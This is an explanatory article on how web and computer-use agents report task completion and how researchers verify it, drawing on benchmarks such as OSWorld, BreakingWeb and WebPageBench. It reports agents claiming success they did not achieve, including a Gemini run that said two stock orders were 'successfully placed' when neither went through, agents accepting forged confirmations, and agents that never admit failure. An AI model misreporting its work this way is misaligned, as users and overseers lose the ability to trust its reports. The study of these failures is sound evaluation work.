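# Claimed and verified task completion by web and computer-use agents

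## What is a completion claim, and what makes it true?

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software through a screen, page text, a mouse and a keyboard. A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser. People give these agents tasks such as filling in a form, booking a room, or cleaning up a spreadsheet and saving it under a new name. The agent works alone until it stops, and usually reports in a message that the task is finished.

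A completion claim is a statement by the agent, in words or in a status field, that the task succeeded. The claim is true if the website, file or database is now in the condition the user asked for, regardless of the agent's wording or confidence. Developers and researchers use "done", "completed" and "success" for several different things, and a figure based on one meaning doesn't apply to the others.

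### How an agent runs

The model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it cannot operate a computer directly. The harness, the software around the model, shows it the page or screen, carries out its actions and ends the run.

The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, described the cycle in five steps. The developer's program sends the task to the model. The model returns a request for one or more actions, such as clicking at a certain pixel and then typing. The harness performs the actions in order, captures the updated screen and sends the image back. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's equivalent page for Claude, calls this repetition the "agent loop", and Google documents the same cycle for its Gemini models.

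Some harnesses convert the web page into text and send that instead of a picture. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents with each kind of input in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. The current edition of OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts to operate the interface, so that a single request can contain many actions and even a loop.

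In all of these designs, the model learns the effect of a click only from the next observation. The click may have missed, or the site may have dropped the form. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and suggests a prompt that asks for a screenshot and a one-sentence assessment after every step. Even a careful check can mislead, because the screen may not match what is in the database. Some test pages that Yin and colleagues built display a "Saved" notice although nothing has reached the server.

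A run can end in three ways in the setup of Yin and colleagues: the agent declares it finished, the action or time budget runs out (they allowed 40 actions), or the harness hits an error it cannot recover from. Budgets vary a lot. Anthropic's sample program stops after 10 rounds by default and OpenAI's after 20 responses, while *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 steps on desktop tasks. The amount of work in a step also varies. In the system *CURA* studied, shell commands and file reads do not use up steps, so one step can contain many calls to the model. *CANDID* (2026), which tried budgets of 15, 50 and 100 steps, separates the runs that hit the limit by whether the agent was caught repeating the same action or was still doing something new when the steps ran out.

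### Three signals that look alike

The first signal is the completion action, the command (often "done") by which an agent ends its own run. In Yin and colleagues' classification, an agent can take this action without claiming success. For example, it can issue "done" while explaining that it never found the right date. In other designs, the agent makes a claim about the outcome by issuing the command. The instructions in Kumar and colleagues' system describe `done` as declaring the task successfully completed and offer a separate `fail` tool. *CUA-Gym* (2026) has a single `terminate` action, which the agent uses to declare either success or failure.

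The OpenAI and Anthropic loops end when the model sends a message without requesting another action, so they need no separate completion action. Anthropic's sample code treats such a turn as task completion, whereas OpenAI reminds developers that the last output may be an answer or a request for help. An agent that stops to ask which of two hotels the user meant therefore ends the loop in the same way as an agent that has booked one.

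That last message is the second signal. It may be the only one that someone using a finished product sees, and it is hard to score because it is free text. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents call database functions and do not operate a screen. Advani used word patterns to sort the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs. Phrases such as "successfully" marked a completion claim, and phrases such as "unable to process" marked an admission of failure. For 361 messages, about a fifth, both patterns matched or neither did.

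The third signal, a structured status field, avoids this problem. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks that Advani also used, the agent writes `success` or `fail` into a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret prose. The field is informative only if the agent sometimes writes `fail`. Two of the four agent designs wrote `success` in all 2,602 runs in which they wrote a status, so Advani left both out of the analysis. Across all four designs, 3,120 of 8,190 runs ended with no status.

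Even the people who build the tools can easily confuse these signals. In the open-source library browser-use, `is_done()` returns whether the agent ended its run, and `is_successful()` returns whether the agent rated the run a success. In June 2026, Browser Use's *Output Format* described both functions as checking whether the agent had "completed successfully". The October edition corrects this, stating that `is_done()` does not imply success, that `is_successful()` is the agent's own assessment, and that developers should verify a purchase or a submitted form against the destination system. Anyone who built a dashboard based on the June wording could have counted every finished run as a success.

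OpenAI's interface also uses a misleading status label. It marks each action request "completed" when the model has finished writing the request, before the harness has carried out the action.

### The end state

The end state is the condition of the website, files, applications or database after the run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) defines a task as an environment *E*, its initial state *s*⁰, an instruction *p* and a verification function *V*. The agent acts until it stops or reaches the limit, producing a record of the run, τ, and a final state *s*ᵀ. The score is *V*(τ, *s*ᵀ).

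*V* can read the record of the run, so it could take the agent's statements into account. Here, however, a task counts as verified complete only if its end state passes a check that was fixed before the run and does not depend on what the agent says.

Yin and colleagues divide such a check into changes the agent must make and things it must leave alone. In their example, an agent told to mark all five unread invoice emails as read fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one unrelated message. *EgoUseBench* (2026) applies the same idea to a shopping cart, which must hold the requested tortilla and spread in the right quantities with no extras. Neither the order of the items nor any detour affects the score, so an agent that picks the wrong spread and swaps it for the right one before the end gets full credit.

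A small tutorial from OpenAI shows a completion claim and the check behind it. A program types a fictional dispatch note into an editor on an isolated desktop and saves it. It then reads the saved file independently of the screen, and only then prints "Verified". The program does not start if the note already exists, because a leftover from an earlier run would pass the check with no work done.

A completion claim is true or false relative to a check, and the check can be wrong. For example, one of the 361 tasks that Kumar and colleagues ran scored zero because the benchmark's evaluation code crashed.

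### One booking, four outcomes

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book a double room at the Harbour House hotel for the nights of 14 and 15 March. The check, written beforehand, is that the hotel's reservation database ends up with exactly one new booking, in the user's name, for a double room on those two nights, and that no other reservation has changed.

| Outcome | Reservation database after the run | Agent's report |
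|---|---|---|
| True claim | One correct booking | "I have booked your room." |
| False success | No booking, or one for the wrong nights | "I have booked your room." |
| Honest failure | No correct booking | "The site rejected the card, so you have no room yet." |
| Unreported success | One correct booking | No claim: the agent runs out of steps while looking for a confirmation page |

The difficulty is that the user receives the same sentence in the first two rows. A second, unwanted booking also counts as false success under this check, even though the sentence about the room is literally correct.

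If an agent books a hotel room but doesn't report it, the user may well book again and pay for two rooms. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar failure in simulated houses, with agents that move about and handle objects. It scored each run on whether the agent reached the goal, and then on whether it also ended with a correct report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. When a correct report was also required, they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often reached the goal and then kept acting until its steps ran out. The paper required a report with content because an agent asked to find out whether a lamp is on can stop at the right moment and still give the wrong answer, which a score based on stopping alone would miss.

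The table leaves out failed runs in which the agent made no claim before it ran out of steps, the harness crashed or something external stopped the run. These runs count as failures, but they are neither false successes nor honest failures, because the agent gave neither a false statement nor a warning.

All of these categories together account for every run in a test. Kumar and colleagues ran a system built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work:

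- 267 true claims
- 64 false successes
- no honest failures
- 23 successes without a claim
- 7 failures without a claim, six of them out of steps and one cut off by the model provider's content filter

Most of the 23 are probably not oversights, because OSWorld includes 27 impossible requests that an agent should refuse, and the system correctly refused 20 of them.

A "false success" is a claim of success that does not match the end state, whatever the agent intended. An agent fooled by a forged "Saved" notice and an agent that made up a confirmation number would both be counted as false successes. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception in their runs, and counting false reports cannot show whether they are mistakes or something worse.

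### Two rates, two denominators

These counts give two natural error rates. The share of claims that are wrong is the fraction of tasks claimed complete that in fact failed. It matters to a user deciding whether to believe a message like "I have booked your room". The share of failures claimed as successes is the fraction of failed tasks that the agent reported as complete. It matters to someone who relies on the agent to report its failures.

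The share of claims that are false can differ widely from the share of failures claimed as successes. Suppose an agent claims success on every task it completes and on 90% of those it fails (invented numbers again). If it succeeds at 80 tasks in 100, it makes 80 true claims and 18 false ones, so 18 of its 98 claims (18%) are false. If it succeeds at only 50, it makes 50 true claims and 45 false ones, so 45 of its 95 claims (47%) are false. The share of failures claimed as successes is 90% in both cases.

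In general, if *p* is the success rate and *a* is the share of failures claimed as successes, the share of claims that are wrong is *a*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)). A more capable agent's claims are therefore more trustworthy even if it admits no larger a share of its failures. At 95 successes in 100, about 5% of claims are wrong. Admitting more failures, without succeeding more often, helps less than one might expect. If the agent with 50 successes claimed only 45% of its failures as successes, 31% of its claims would still be wrong, a larger share than for the agent with 80 successes that admits almost none of its failures.

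When the same agent is given harder tasks, *p* drops, so a reassuring figure from easy tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on difficult ones. Capability also doesn't help a user who relies on the agent to report its failures. The agent with 80 successes fails 20 times and reports only two of those failures.

The counts from Kumar and colleagues are very close to the invented ones. With qwen3.7-plus, 64 of 331 claims of success were wrong (19%), and 64 of 71 failures ended in a claim of success (90%). They ran the same tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model. It made more wrong claims, 118 of 214 (55%), but only 118 of its 248 failures ended in a claim of success (48%). The stronger system is therefore far more reliable when measured by the share of claims that are wrong, but far less reliable when measured by the share of failures reported as successes.

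Readers comparing two papers have to check the denominator of each rate, because the names are not much help. Yin and colleagues report a "false-positive rate", which is the fraction of runs ending with a completion action in which the task had failed. If the completion action is treated as a claim, this is the share of claims that are wrong. In standard statistical usage, the denominator would be all failed tasks, so the same name would mean the share of failed tasks that the agent claimed to have completed.

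## How do researchers establish what the agent actually did?

The surest way to check a completion claim is to read the website's database, which researchers can do on websites they run themselves. On a test computer, they can inspect the files and settings the agent leaves behind. On someone else's website, they usually have only a recording of the run, and a person or another language model has to judge from it whether the agent completed the task.

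### Comparing the database before and after

Yin and colleagues host seven websites themselves, so they can reset the database before each run and read it afterwards. Their scoring program checks the changes to the database against a specification of required and forbidden changes.

For the task with the five invoice emails, a run passes only if the database afterward shows all the required changes and no changes to any other message.

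| Changes found (*C*) | All of *R* made? | Other messages untouched? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four invoices marked as read | No | Yes | Fail, with partial credit |
| Five invoices marked as read | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Five invoices and one unrelated email | Yes | No | Fail |

The comparison can miss unwanted changes if the specification is incomplete. For example, if it doesn't require the user's contacts to stay the same, an agent could delete one and still pass. The comparison also doesn't work when the task is a question, since looking up last month's best-selling product doesn't change the database. Benchmarks then compare the agent's answer with a stored one, and this step introduces many scoring errors.

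WebArena, a widely used benchmark with 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, originally checked the agent's answer, the final page's address and the page's contents. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a corrected release that uses a log of the traffic between browser and server, and a form in which the agent states what kind of task it performed and whether it succeeded. An agent that opens the right page but never retrieves the requested data passed in the original version but fails in the new one.

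A check based on a traffic log looks for a particular browser request, so it can miss the same result reached another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that calls the sites' programming interfaces directly, so it needed different checks. A log also does not show the database itself. Yin and colleagues forge server responses on some of their test sites, and a check that relied on those responses would pass failed runs.

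### Scripts that inspect files and settings

OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks in a virtual machine running Linux. When the agent stops, a script written for the task fetches something from the machine, such as a saved spreadsheet or a browser setting, and compares it with the expected result, without checking the steps the agent took.

A script also doesn't check anything its author didn't think to test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, inspected every OSWorld task and found some checks too lax and others too strict. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The script tests only whether the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script also requires a pickup and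 return time of 12 PM, which the user never mentioned.

OSWorld contained these mistakes too, although its team spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), other developers still reported about 300 problems, which took around ten people two months to fix. One instruction asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. The corrected check accepts the result whether or not the empty line is double-spaced. The team mostly changed the scripts rather than the instructions, but Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions have changed since, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

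By August 2026 the best score on the corrected version was 86.0%, according to *Computer-use leaderboards*, a page kept by Yutori, a company that builds browser agents. OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and are scored on many weighted checkpoints instead of a single pass or fail. The best agent on Yutori's page passed every checkpoint in only 20.6% of tasks. An agent's report that it is done is less informative on long tasks, because the agent can pass most of the checkpoints and still be wrong to say it finished.

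### Live websites

Researchers can't read a real shop's order database, and they shouldn't place hundreds of real orders to test an agent. Live sites also change. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

The Online-Mind2Web benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 live websites and uses human judgment as its reference standard. At least two reviewers compare the task description with the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers see what the site displayed, so a misleading confirmation page could fool them as well as the agent. They also disagree about what counts as success. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revision of another live-site benchmark, clarified the tasks and scoring rules, and its reviewers then agreed with each other 95.9%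 of the time.

Human review is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, an LLM judge that works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It decides between success and failure from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

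Xue and colleagues excluded the agent's final message from WebJudge's input because these messages often contained made-up content, which led an earlier judge to pass failed runs. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the leaderboard, forbids developers to include any of the agent's statements in what they submit to the judge.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with the human reviewers on 85.7% of runs. That is accurate enough for estimating an overall success rate, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular claim is true. For Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, human reviewers passed 184 of the 300 runs (61.3%) and WebJudge passed 175 (58.3%). The two disagreed on 49 runs, so WebJudge must have rejected 29 that the humans passed and passed 20 that they rejected. These errors largely cancel in the total, but about one in nine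 of the runs WebJudge passed had failed.

Operator's 61.3% was the best result at the time. In August 2026, the leader under human review was Handoff, an agent from Hark, with 97.7%. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%, a difference of one task in 300. Careerflow reviews runs for the leaderboard and charges developers $3,500 for a full set. A table at Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* still lists 42.33% as the best score, but it covers only models from 2025 and its maintainers have paused updates.

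Scores from the leaderboard's automatic track need more caution. Yutori (2026) notes that GPT-5.4's 92.8% comes from that track and is "self-reported", meaning that the developer supplied the score, not that the agent reported its own success. Careerflow lists a different agent built on GPT-5.4 at 57.3% under human review, but the two used different harnesses, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone.

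Online-Mind2Web mostly tests finding things, so even a 97.7% score is little evidence of how well an agent handles purchases and applications. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these with 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including orders, bookings and job applications. A person first completes each task and identifies the final request, the message to the server that would submit the order, booking or application. When an agent triggers that request, the test software copies its contents and blocks it before it reaches the platform. An LLM judge then compares the contents with the person's version, along with video, screenshots, network traffic, browser actions and the agent's messages.

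This method gets much closer to the end state than a screenshot does, but the end state is never reached. Nobody learns whether the shop would have accepted the order, and the agent never sees a genuine confirmation page, so the test can't establish whether a claim made after seeing one would be true. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out tasks with irreversible steps before the final request.

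In April 2026, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Newer models have since replaced both. The judge, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

The second of those agreement figures is much worse than it looks. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs and the humans passed 13, with 23 disagreements. Since 10 and 13 make 23, the published figures imply that the judge and the humans never passed the same run and agreed only on failures. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the humans 92% of the time, so when successes are rare, an agreement rate is almost no evidence of whether a judge can recognise one. The same arithmetic gives a far better result for Sonnet, where the humans also passed 47 of the 51 runs that the judge passed.

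### How well do LLM judges match experts?

The judge's precision, the share of the runs it passes that actually succeeded, is a more useful measure. Its recall is the share of real successes that it passes.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, had six experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the benchmarks' own scripts. No judge reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that any judge passed had failed. One reason was that judges tended to accept an agent's mistaken account of its own work. More evidence didn't necessarily help. A judge built on GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with a screenshot and the page's text than with the screenshot alone.

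The scripts had the opposite weakness of rejecting successful runs. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine could fail by answering "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, because the script accepted only the park's name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena was 55.1% according to the experts and 30.8% according to the scripts.

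These judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and their weakness came partly from their design. On the same collection, Xue and colleagues got 82.0% precision from WebJudge with o4-mini, close to that of the scripts, although it also rejected many real successes.

### When the check is wrong

If a check rejects a run that did what the user asked, the agent's true claim of success is recorded as false. Researchers have tried to count such cases in several audits.

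In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two LLM judges labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the judges disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong.

| Benchmark | What its check examines | Failures audited | Task actually completed | Task broken |
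|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer, page address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a stored one | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena, where the check reads the records directly, had no wrong verdicts, though 24 runs is a small sample. The last two columns also affect completion claims differently. One of the broken OSWorld tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. That failure shouldn't count against the agent, but an agent that claimed to have completed the task would still be wrong. A true claim could be counted as a false success only in the 16 runs where the agent had completed the task.

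In a larger audit, Gan, He and colleagues (*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and had people review every recorded failure. The reviewers overturned between 9 and 14 verdicts per configuration, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They gave most weight to the state of the website, then to the screenshots, and never let the agent's own notes override either. This rule was sensible because in failed runs the agent sometimes wrote that the task was nearly complete when it had never saved the form.

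*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, corrected 71 of WebArena's 812 tasks. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 and cut wrongly recorded failures by about 11% for the one agent it tested.

Ambiguous instructions are harder to fix, because the agent's interpretation and the one the checking script tests for may both be reasonable. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the scripts test for. The success rate of an agent using GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.1%. In some of the original failures, therefore, the agent had understood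 the request differently, and its claim to have finished may have been true under its own interpretation.

Checks also pass some runs that failed, which hides false successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a WebArena task in which the correct travel time was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for one leg and 8 for the other, a total of 53, but the benchmark's LLM judge accepted it. Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they couldn't measure how often this happens. According to expert labels from Lù and colleagues, about 16% of the runs that the scripts passed had failed.

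A rough calculation suggests that wrongly rejected runs account for only a minority of the false successes. Of the OSWorld failures that Dong and colleagues audited, 14% were really successes. Kumar and colleagues recorded 71 failures for their system built on qwen3.7-plus, so at the same rate about ten would be successes. Even if the agent had claimed success in all ten, its wrong claims would drop only from 64 to 54 of 331, or from 19% to 16%. The 14% comes from just 57 runs by other agents, so the true rate could be quite different, but it would have to be several times higher to account for most of the false successes.

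## How often do browser agents finish failed web tasks as if they had succeeded?

The rate depends on whether the website is working properly and, almost as much, on the harness. In tests published in September 2026 on mock websites that worked normally, agents running on the browser-use library had failed in 21% to 29% of the runs they ended as finished. With a different harness, OpenHands, the range was 1% to 10%. In a separate test, on websites that researchers had deliberately made to malfunction, it was 54% to 85%.

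These figures count completion actions, so they only approximate the share of claims that are wrong.

### Making a working website misbehave

The 54% to 85% figure comes from BreakingWeb, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues. It has 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including copies of Gmail, Amazon, Booking and the stock-trading app Robinhood. Each agent attempts every task once on the normal site and once after the researchers have changed how the site behaves, starting fresh each time. The instruction and the check on the site's database stay the same, so the difference in pass rates measures the effect of the change.

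The changes act at four layers:

- **Seed:** content that is already on the site when the page loads, such as a phishing email or a lookalike product.
- **Server:** alterations to the stored data, such as scrambled timestamps or a hidden label.
- **Network:** interference with requests during the run, such as a temporary error, outdated data or a forged success reply.
- **Client:** faults on the page itself, such as a button that ignores a click or a label beside the wrong field.

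About 60% of the changes use one layer, and the rest combine two or three. In one task, the agent has to add the cheapest electronics item, a $7.99 USB-C cable, to the cart. The changed version adds three similar cables at the same price. The first two attempts to add anything to the cart also fail, although the site reports that they worked.

Five design rules keep the changes fair. The same random seed must always produce the same change, and the change must resemble a fault that real websites have. It must mainly test one ability, such as waiting or checking a result. A competent user must be able to get around it with a few extra actions. The agent must be able to detect it from the page, from the server's status code or by reading a field back. This last rule matters most for completion claims, because it means an agent that wrongly declared itself finished could have detected the fault.

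### Results by model

Yin and colleagues tested six agents that read the page as text and three that saw only screenshots. In the table, "finished" means that the agent ended the run with a completion action.

| Agent | Passed, normal sites | Passed, changed sites | Finished runs that had failed, changed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
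| GPT-5.4, text | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Opus 4.7, text | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Sonnet 4.6, text | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, text | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 94% |

The two Gemini and two GPT agents that read text took the completion action in 99% to 100% of their runs on changed sites, so their figures in the last column are essentially their failure rates. GPT-5.4, for example, failed 64.9% of its runs, and 65% of its finished runs had failed. When an agent ends practically every run this way, users can't tell from the completion action whether the run worked.

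Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 finished only about 65% of their runs, more likely because of the time limit than because of caution. More than half of the runs they finished had failed, so they weren't much more selective about when to stop. The time limit was between 10 and 20 minutes depending on the model, and Sonnet's average run took 13 minutes, compared with about two for Gemini 3 Flash.

Yin and colleagues also sorted the failures by how the run ended. In a "belief failure", the agent takes the completion action although a required change is missing. These made up 75% of the classified failures of the six text-based agents. Another 18% were "overreach", where the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. In the remaining 7%, the agent got stuck, for example by repeating the same click.

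The 75% figure excludes 250 failed runs that fit none of the categories, mostly because the agent never took a completion action. The published counts imply that all 250 came from Opus and Sonnet. Including them lowers the share of belief failures to 66% (1,380 of 2,091).

The researchers identified "belief failures" by the agent's last action, which is only indirect evidence of what the agent believed. They also searched its final reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "done", and found at least one in 1,134 of the 1,380 cases. That suggests most of these agents thought they had succeeded, but the search would also match "not saved". In some of the 1,380 cases, the agent could have stopped and admitted the problem, although agents had a separate action for reporting that a task was impossible. The instructions also told the text-based agents to verify that the task was complete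 before finishing.

The screenshot-only agents, by contrast, took the completion action in only 38% to 51% of runs on changed sites, and 57% of their classified failures were cases of getting stuck. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with belief failures making up two-thirds of its total. Getting stuck is a worse result for capability but arguably safer for the user, who isn't told that an order has gone through when it hasn't.

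### Forged success

One group of changes directly tests whether an agent checks its work. When the agent submits a form, the test software blocks the request from reaching the server and returns a fake success reply. In some versions, the page also shows a green confirmation banner. After a set number of fake replies, requests go through normally. The agent can recover by reopening the cart or order, seeing that nothing has changed, and trying again.

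The six text-based agents encountered forged success in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. Failure rates by model ranged from 62% to 94%, with GPT-5.4-mini's the highest. The overall 70% is only slightly above the same agents' 67% failure rate across all their runs on changed sites.

Compared with the normal site, the pass rate fell by 51.5 percentage points on tasks where the only change was a request that silently failed, and by 4.8 points on tasks where the only change was the addition of lookalike items. The two groups contain different tasks, and Yin and colleagues don't treat the contrast as proof of cause. They also ran a controlled test that raised the number of intercepted requests from zero to three on the same tasks. The pass rates of all three agents tested fell at every step.

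In one of the recorded runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the imitation Amazon. It submitted the return and received a forged success reply. At step 5 it declared the run finished without checking the order's status, although the database was unchanged. The same agent passed the same task on the normal site. Skipping the check doesn't affect the result when the website works, so tests on working websites can't be used to distinguish agents that check from those that don't.

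Agents can report success even when the screen shows evidence of failure. In another run, Gemini had to sell the worst-performing shares in an account and spend the proceeds on the best-performing ones. The site first returned real errors, and the agent sensibly switched to a different type of order. It then received forged replies with the status "pending". Its final message explicitly claimed that both orders "were successfully placed" and that it had sold all 92 shares, but neither trade had gone through.

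### How people did on the same tasks

The agents' failures on the changed tasks would reflect the tasks more than the agents if people failed them too, so Yin and colleagues had four people attempt 140 of the tasks. Different people did the normal and changed versions of each task. On their first attempt, people passed 76.4% of tasks on the normal sites and 66.4% on the changed ones. When each person repeated the task immediately after a reset, the pass rates rose to 80.7% on the normal sites and 75.0% on the changed ones.

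Comparing first attempts is fairer because the agents carried no memory from one run to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 4 points behind people on normal sites and 22 points behind on changed sites. The gap is approximate because the agent's figures cover all 519 tasks. On the changes that mainly test verification, people passed 85% and the text-based agents between 20% and 41%, though the human figure comes from few tasks. The changes raised people's median time by only 8%.

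The human participants were research collaborators, whose individual pass rates on first attempts at normal tasks ranged from 60% to 89%. The human results include only pass rates, so they don't show how often a person wrongly thought they had completed a task.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between people and models in *StressWeb*, which used 149 tasks across ten generated websites. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint on both normal and disturbed sites. None of the eight models passed more than 61.4% of checkpoints, even on the normal sites. When a site required a double click instead of the usual single click, without notice, the models' checkpoint pass rates fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. The students needed less than one extra step on average.

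### When nobody has tampered with the site

Every BreakingWeb run on a changed site contained a fault the researchers had inserted, and the results depend on which faults they chose and how many of each. On real websites, an agent would meet a silently dropped request only occasionally. How often is unknown, so the range of 54% to 85% cannot be converted into an error rate for ordinary use.

Yin and colleagues report pass rates for the normal sites, but not the share of completion actions that were wrong. If every successful run ended with a completion action, that share cannot exceed the failure rate, which was 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37% for Gemini 3 Flash, 39% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for GPT-5.4-mini, all reading text. These are the four agents that almost always declared the task finished on changed sites. If they did the same on normal sites, the share that was wrong is close to their failure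 rate.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) measured this rate directly in *WebPageBench*. They built six Russian-language mock websites, including a marketplace, a grocery service and a rail ticket office. The sites log each meaningful step, such as choosing a fare or paying. A run passes if the log contains every event the task requires, with the right values. The harness separately records its own signal that the agent has finished, so the researchers can compare it with the log.

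The results for two models in three harnesses depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. The counts below are calculated from the published rates on 152 tasks.

| Model | Harness | Verified success | Finished runs that had failed | Failed runs that ended as finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | browser-use | 70.4% | 44 of 151 (29%) | 44 of 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 59.2% | 62 of 152 (41%) | 62 of 62 |
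| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 62.5% | 5 of 97 (5%) | 5 of 57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | browser-use | 71.1% | 43 of 151 (28%) | 43 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 82.2% | 27 of 152 (18%) | 27 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 57.2% | 1 of 70 (1%) | 1 of 65 |

With browser-use, GPT-5.6 Luna marked 44 of its 45 failed runs as finished, but with OpenHands it marked only 5 of 57. Any false-completion rate for the model should therefore be reported with the harness used. OpenManus, as tested here, runs on top of browser-use and mainly changes the prompts. Using it made Gemini's completion signal more reliable and Luna's less reliable.

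OpenHands gives users fewer false completion signals, but Gemini succeeded less often with it, and 18 of Gemini's 87 successes with OpenHands ended without a completion signal. The published rates also don't show in how many of the runs without a signal the agent reported that it had failed, so many runs may have ended without telling the user either way.

The screenshot-only agents again differed from one another. Microsoft's Fara-1.5-9B completed 97 tasks but signalled completion on only 75 of them. OpenCUA-72B signalled all of its successes, but about 42% of its completion signals were wrong.

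The tests behind the 21% to 29% for browser-use and BreakingWeb's 54% to 85% both used that library, but their models, tasks and language differed, so the gap does not show that faulty websites more than double the rate. The *WebPageBench* figures also come from a single run per combination, and 87 of the 152 tasks are copies of others with a different date picker, menu or colour scheme. The event log can pass an agent that made an unwanted extra change, because the check looks only for the events on its list.

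### 160 runs without an honest failure

In a much smaller experiment, an independent researcher recorded what the agents claimed as well as how their runs ended. Mistral Small and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b each attempted four simple tasks, 20 times per task, with no deliberate interference. After each run, a script checked the page against a success condition that the researcher had set beforehand and never showed to the agent.

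The numbers of false successes were:

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Count elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false successes in 160 runs, and in no run did the agent report that it had failed. The only other failures the researcher describes are five deletion runs in which Mistral Small used up its steps without reporting any result. Kumar and colleagues' desktop system never reported a failure either, so the pattern isn't limited to one homemade harness. On three of the four tasks, though, at least one model had nearly the same outcome every time, so a different choice of tasks could have produced almost any total.

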